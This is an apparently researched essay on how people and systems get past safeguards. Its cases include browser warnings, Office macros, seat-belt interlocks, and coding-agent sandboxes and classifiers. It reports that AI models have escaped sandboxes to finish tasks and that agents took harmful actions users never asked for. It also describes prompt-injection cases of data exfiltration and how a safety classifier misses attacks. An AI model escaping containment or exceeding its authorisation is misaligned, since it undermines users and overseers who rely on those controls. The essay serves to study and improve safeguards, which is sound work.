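In its first public response, OpenAI expressed sympathy for the family and said it was reviewing the lawsuit. It said ChatGPT directs people to crisis helplines, and acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones (Law Commentary, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen’s Suicide*). The company promised stronger safeguards for long conversations (Fortune, 2025). It also planned parental controls and was considering a network of licensed professionals who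 could respond through ChatGPT (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide*, 2025).

A safeguard that weakens as a conversation gets longer could fail even if the user never tries to get round it. OpenAI's admission points to this problem, which studies of single refusals miss. In such a case the model's behaviour has changed rather than the user's, although the two changes could be hard to tell apart in practice.

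The Raines want damages and a court order that would, among other things, make ChatGPT refuse questions about self-harm methods and automatically end conversations that mention suicide or self-harm. Refusing those questions would restore something like the old rule, but ending the conversations would go much further and also cut off people who mention suicide because they want help.

KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that families suing OpenAI were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible. By then OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco Superior Court, where the Raines had filed theirs, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

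## Designs that remove, narrow or replace the way past

The Raines want ChatGPT to refuse questions about self-harm methods however a user words them. Designers of other products have already tried building safeguards with no easy bypass, making the bypass less prominent, asking people less often, letting software decide, writing clearer prompts and giving some people an official exception. Most of these remedies make things harder for people who were right to bypass the safeguard. If they make things hard enough, those people look for a workaround or another tool.

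### Browser errors with no link to proceed

HSTS is a setting that removes the link for bypassing some of Chrome's certificate warnings. It lets the site's owner, rather than the visitor, decide whether those warnings can be bypassed. During a normal secure visit, the site instructs the browser to apply the setting for a fixed period, often a year.

Removing the link that lets visitors past a browser's certificate warning should keep them from getting practice at dismissing it. It should also stop someone who wrongly thinks the warning is a false alarm from connecting to an attacker. But when it really is a false alarm, such as when a site's owner forgets to renew a certificate, the browser locks out every visitor until the owner fixes it.

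Switching browsers can defeat HSTS. Each browser keeps its own record of sites' HSTS instructions, so one that has never visited the site may show the ordinary warning, with its click-through link, unless the site is on the browser's built-in list. A developer blocked in Chrome may therefore be able to click through in another browser without knowing the hidden keyword.

### Macros in downloaded files

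Running macros in Office files from the internet now takes more steps, but Microsoft still allows it. Windows labels files saved from the internet with the Mark of the Web. Office used to open these files with macros switched off and show a banner with an "Enable content" button. One click ran the macros and made Office trust the file from then on. The newer banner has no such button, according to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*. To run the macros, a user has to open the file's properties in Windows and tick "Unblock".

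The longer route should interrupt an automatic click, because the user has to leave the document and do something unfamiliar. It is less effective against misplaced trust. A criminal can put instructions for unblocking an invoice in the email, and someone who believes the invoice came from a real supplier may follow them.

The change also caused trouble for businesses that rely on macros. It could affect files on a company's own network, for example if an employee reached the server through its IP address. Microsoft began previewing the change in April 2022 but withdrew it from its main release channel on 7 July "based on feedback", according to a notice reproduced in AskWoody's *dear microsoft dont give up on this please*. The rollout resumed on 27 July.

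Attackers had already begun switching to other kinds of attachment. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that criminals' use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same period, the number of campaigns using container files (such as ZIP archives) or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. A container carried the Mark of the Web, but the document inside it did not, so the victim saw the old banner and could still enable macros with one click.

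These figures end before the general release, so they can't measure the block's effect. They more likely reflect Microsoft's announcements, which began in October 2021, and the choices of a few large criminal groups. Attackers who change methods presumably expect the old ones to stop working, which is some evidence for the block. But Proofpoint counted campaigns, not victims, so total infections may not have fallen.

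### Cars that would not start

In the 1970s, American drivers defeated a safeguard that had no override. From August 1973, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required new cars to have a seat-belt interlock, which let the engine start only if the driver was in the seat and had fastened the belt or at least pulled it out. Earlier cars had a buzzer and a warning light, which drivers turned off by fastening the belt behind them or tying a knot in it. The interlock was meant to prevent both tricks.

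The seat belt interlock worked well at first. *Buckling Up* (Transportation Research Board, 2004) cites a study in 19 cities that found 67% of people in 1974 cars with the interlock wore belts, compared with about 28% in 1973 cars with only a buzzer and light. Many drivers then disconnected the interlock or found a way round it. Congress soon prohibited NHTSA from requiring interlocks or continuous buzzers, and according to the National Academies, the 1974 law still restricted the agency about three decades later.

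The replacement was a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds. In a 1976 test with rental cars, 13.1% of drivers with this reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder.

By 1977, most of the gain from the interlock had apparently disappeared. Automotive Fleet's *Seat Belt Usage Down* (1977) reports NHTSA's observations of about 54,000 drivers in 11 cities. Of those in 1974 cars, 29.2% wore belts, close to the 28% found earlier in 1973 cars. The two surveys covered different cities, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that defeating the interlock left people less willing to wear belts than they were at the start. Belt use was lower in newer cars, falling to 19.8% in 1977 models, which NHTSA attributed partly to less convenient and less comfortable belts.

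The interlock failed mainly because drivers worked around it, not because they stopped noticing it. A driver who disconnected it never had to deal with it again, whereas a person who ignores a browser warning will see another one. Drivers also complained, understandably, that the interlock applied even when they only wanted to let the engine idle or move the car slowly.

NHTSA had some warning that drivers would disable the interlock. In an earlier study it had funded, rental-car drivers wore belts on 56% of trips with an interlock, 49% to 51% with reminders alone and 23% with neither. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect the system in their own car. Few people rewire a rental car, so the trial measured the interlock's effect without the workaround that later defeated it. Tests of AI safeguards could miss workarounds in the same way if participants have no time or reason to look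 for them.

Belt use eventually rose for other reasons. States began passing seat-belt laws in the 1980s, and by the early 2000s national use had reached 75%. It was 80% in states where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and 69% elsewhere. The Transportation Research Board credits most of the gains of the 1990s to stronger laws and well-publicised enforcement. The laws may have lasted better than the interlock partly because drivers couldn't avoid a fine by disconnecting a wire. But belts had also become more comfortable, and more people believed in them.

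A milder interlock may do better. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* describes a test of one that acts on the gearshift instead of the ignition. Drivers wore belts for 85% of their travel in the first week, with a reminder, and 89% in the second, with the interlock. In the comparison group, belt use fell from 77% to 69%. The two groups' changes differ by 12 points, but 8 of those points come from the unexplained fall in the comparison group. Drivers also had little reason to disconnect the interlock, since they used it for only a week in a borrowed car.

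### A warning with an obvious way back

Browser makers can leave the override in place and discourage people from using it. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues describe in *Improving SSL Warnings* how Google redesigned Chrome's certificate warning in 2014. The old version made going back and proceeding equally prominent. The new one has a bright blue button for going back and hides the link to proceed until users click a plain link marked "Advanced".

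The researchers also rewrote the text. To find out which change mattered, they randomly assigned some users of pre-release versions to one of four warnings, each shown more than 4,000 times.

| Text | Design | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the design. Google released the grey version to everyone, and adherence among ordinary users rose from 37% to 62%.

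People didn't understand the new warning much better than the old one. In a survey, 49% correctly answered a two-choice question about what might happen if they ignored the warning, compared with 38% for the old text and the 50% expected from guessing. Felt and colleagues acknowledge that they failed at their main goal, which was to help people make an informed decision.

The redesign seems to make inattention safer without reducing it, because a user who habitually clicks the most prominent button now goes back instead of proceeding. It probably does little to stop people who are sure that the site is safe, since they can still find the link. The extra click by itself also deters few people. In the earlier Chrome experiment with a copy of Firefox's warning, Felt and colleagues found that 98% of people who took the first step past it also took the second.

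Adherence was still 61% several months after the release, even though the effect of a new appearance can fade, as it partly did for varied warnings in the app-store experiment. This is mildly reassuring, but most Chrome users saw no more than one certificate warning a month, and the design might not stay effective at fifty prompts a day. The figures also combine all users, so they could hide a decline among the people who saw warnings most often.

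It is less clear how much safer people became. Felt and colleagues couldn't tell real attacks from false alarms, and if nearly all the warnings were false, most of the additional people who turned back lost access to a harmless page. Some may have opened it in another browser. In the 2009 laboratory study of certificate warnings, a few participants asked to switch browsers because Firefox's warning was too complicated to get past. Google couldn't directly count people who switched, so it watched its help pages for complaints and saw none from users who couldn't find the link.

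### Sandboxes

A coding agent's harness could show fewer permission prompts if the agent could do less damage. In Claude Code's sandbox, the agent can change files only in the project folder, and a separate program restricts its internet traffic to approved sites. The user can still grant exceptions to these limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the operating system enforces the limits, including on any script or program the agent starts.

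Sandboxing makes it less important for the user to understand the command. A user can't tell from the prompt what `python3 setup.py` will do, but inside the sandbox the script can't delete files elsewhere on the computer, whatever it contains. The sandbox has to limit both internet and file access. An agent with unrestricted internet access could send out passwords it had read, and one with unrestricted file access could tamper with the sandbox to get onto the internet.

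Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Suppose a developer used to see 100 prompts a day, one of them dangerous. If the sandbox removes 84 harmless ones, 16 remain, and the chance that each prompt is dangerous rises from 1% to about 6%. By Herley's rule, the developer then has about six times as much reason to read each prompt. The developer also has far fewer prompts to habituate to.

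Anthropic gives no figures on whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote rules saw fewer prompts but approved more unrequested actions. Even if people don't read the prompts more carefully, the sandbox is still useful because it limits the damage from commands that run inside it without anybody's approval.

Sandboxing still has gaps. An agent can ruin the project it is working on, since it has to be able to change those files. Data can also leave through approved sites. In one case reported to Anthropic, a malicious file caused an agent in another product, Claude Cowork, to upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because Cowork has to connect to Anthropic's servers. A tired user can also approve an exception as carelessly as any other request.

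The main drawback of a sandbox is upkeep. According to Anthropic, users have to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Developers who find this too much trouble may turn the sandbox off, as drivers did with the interlock. Agents may also try to escape it. Anthropic says its models have sometimes escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

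Anthropic designed Cowork for people who don't write code, and originally put the whole agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. No program outside the virtual machine could grant an exception, so users had no override to misuse. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't respond. Anthropic later moved the part that talks to the user outside the virtual machine and continued to run commands inside it. The isolation also kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers.

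### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier. Reading files and editing project files need no review. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and internet requests, in up to two stages. The first stage is a fast yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons through the same information and makes the final decision.

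Anthropic tested the two stages on 10,000 actions from its employees' work. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second cut this to 0.4%. But the second stage also let more dangerous actions through. In 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate for the full system could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

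In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) doesn't necessarily authorise overwriting the code's shared history. Anthropic describes auto mode as a big improvement on bypass mode but arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

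When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, and it stops if nobody is there to answer. The classifier should never approve certain actions, called hard denials, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

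Auto mode suspends some earlier overrides. A rule allowing the agent to run any Python script would let most commands skip the classifier, so Claude Code ignores such rules in auto mode and restores them when the user leaves it.

Habituation isn't a problem for the classifier, whose block rate stayed flat in the experiment with 1,053 testers, but it can make other mistakes. Wang and colleagues argue that using one language model to guard another is circular, because an attacker who can manipulate one may be able to manipulate the other. To reduce this risk, Anthropic shows the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It hides the agent's explanations and all tool outputs, including web pages, so text on a malicious page can't reach the classifier directly.

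Sending difficult cases to a person doesn't help if the person approves them. In a third group in Yan's experiment, a model sorted the 18 actions in advance, letting eight through and sending ten to the participant, including all seven that the user hadn't requested. Participants still approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed all 18 actions.

Some developers may have moved to auto mode from bypass mode, which is riskier. Anthropic says that Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing engineers towards bypass mode. A newer figure for the share of sessions that start in bypass mode would help show whether this happened widely.

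### Flagged sessions and staged attacks

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It selected sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from users who had agreed to share data. A model then graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

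These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, ten of which did serious harm. If the systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule out that different flagging rates explain the gap.

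Users also chose their mode, possibly according to the work. Anthropic had advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anyone who followed this advice used manual approval where serious harm was most likely, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. But auto mode allows longer sessions, which have more chances to go wrong, and that would make auto mode look worse. The gap appeared at every level of severity that Anthropic tested, but the same biases could affect all of them. I would treat the result as weak support for auto mode. Randomly assigning willing users to a mode would give a much better answer.

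Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about what it was protecting. For example, the classifier now checks whether code is going to a public or a private destination. Apollo then repeated the test with a set of attacks that included some Anthropic had never seen.

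The share of attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% overall. Among the unseen attacks, it caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had previously missed 12% of the unseen attacks too, it would now miss about 7.8% of them (half of 12%, plus 2% of the other 88%). So the improvement seems to extend beyond the examples Anthropic studied. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to be hard to catch.

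Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection for Anthropic. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. The results for OpenAI's Codex are a better test of automatic review. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded in full-access mode and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer, a reduction of more than two-thirds. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

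### Prompts that show consequences

When an agent does have to ask for approval, it could explain more clearly what will happen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The request shows the right recipient and an ordinary file name, so even an attentive user might approve it.

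The researchers designed a prompt that quotes the user's original restriction and states that the attachment contains data from the full invoices. They compared it with three other prompts in a study of 80 volunteers, 20 for each prompt. Every participant judged six harmless and six unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
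| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it by consequence may have helped further. The adjusted difference from the log was a 7.9-point reduction, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The consequence prompt did no better than the log when the danger depended on several linked steps.

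This approach deals with prompts that aren't worth reading because they reveal too little. In Herley's terms, it raises *d*, the chance that reading the prompt leads the person to avoid the danger, but also *c*, the time and effort of reading. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. With the short description, people rejected 45% of unsafe requests in about 16 seconds each, so reading is worthwhile if the possible loss is more than about 10 hours of work. With the consequence prompt, they rejected 76% in about 33 seconds each, so the possible loss must be more than about 12 hours. The consequence prompt is therefore no more worth reading for routine requests, although it prevents many more mistakes when a lot is at stake.

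The study can't show whether the benefit lasts. Each person saw only 12 requests, and half were unsafe, which gave people good reason to stay alert. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when unsafe requests are rare. An incorrect summary could also make people approve something they would otherwise have questioned. When the researchers tested their monitoring software on its own, it identified 89.2% of 120 violations, so a prompt based on it would sometimes omit the danger.

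The same software was more effective when it blocked suspicious actions. In tests with one agent, unsafe effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 malicious runs, while completed harmless tasks fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120. Software with enough information to write a good warning may often be able to block the action instead.

### Rules that users write in advance

People could also set an agent's permissions before it starts, when no task is waiting. This should reduce inattention and the temptation to approve something just to keep working, but in Yan's experiment it mostly didn't, because participants chose "ask" for most of their rules and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them.

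The "never" rules did work. Participants wrote only 16, but these blocked 31 unrequested actions, which nobody could then approve in a hurry. People who write a "never" rule remove their own option to override, so they may resent it less than a rule that a company imposes. But they have to be willing to write it, and the software has to recognise what it covers. When Yan tested a system for labelling agents' tools, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

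Writing the rules didn't reliably save time either. Participants who wrote rules averaged 129 seconds on their decisions, including setup, compared with 142 seconds for those who reviewed every action, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rule-writers also felt no less in control than the other groups, despite their worse results. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group that wrote rules, so the groups weren't fully randomised.

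### Official exceptions

Some people bypass safeguards because their work requires it. An official exception lets them do so with the organisation's knowledge. Exceptions mainly address workarounds, because employees who can get legitimate access quickly have less reason to borrow a password or learn a trick from a colleague.

Microsoft recommends this approach for macros. A company can check a supplier's macros and then set its computers to trust anything with that supplier's digital signature. Employees don't have to unblock each file, so they get less practice at doing it. But the exceptions can be wider than they need to be. Office will run every macro signed with the same certificate, including any that nobody has checked. Trusting a whole website also gives it extra privileges outside Office.

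Hospitals use logged emergency access for a similar purpose. A doctor who doesn't normally have permission to see a patient's record can open it in an emergency by giving a reason, and someone may review the decision later. This doesn't delay doctors, but it gives them a reason not to look up a neighbour. It works only if emergencies are rare enough to review. In the American barcode study, nurses at four hospitals overrode the drug check nearly 32,000 times in one month. No supervisor could examine each of those overrides, and staff who have to give a reason thousands of times soon start entering one without thinking.

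AI companies can offer a comparable exception to people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. A biologist may need details about a dangerous virus, and a security researcher may need to write code that attacks a computer, so partial answers are not enough for them. In a verified-user programme, the company checks who they are and what they do, then relaxes some refusals in their field. These users no longer have to invent a story or rephrase a request until it works, and the company can look into unusual use by a person it can identify.

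Verification doesn't remove the danger, because a criminal could steal an approved account, and an approved person could misuse their own. It may also exclude students, independent researchers and people who don't want to reveal their identity, who would still have the same reasons to try a jailbreak or an altered open model. A company could test whether its programme reduces workarounds by admitting qualified applicants in random order and comparing jailbreak attempts between those admitted and those still waiting. It would also need to ask both groups what other models they use, since its own logs don't record that use.
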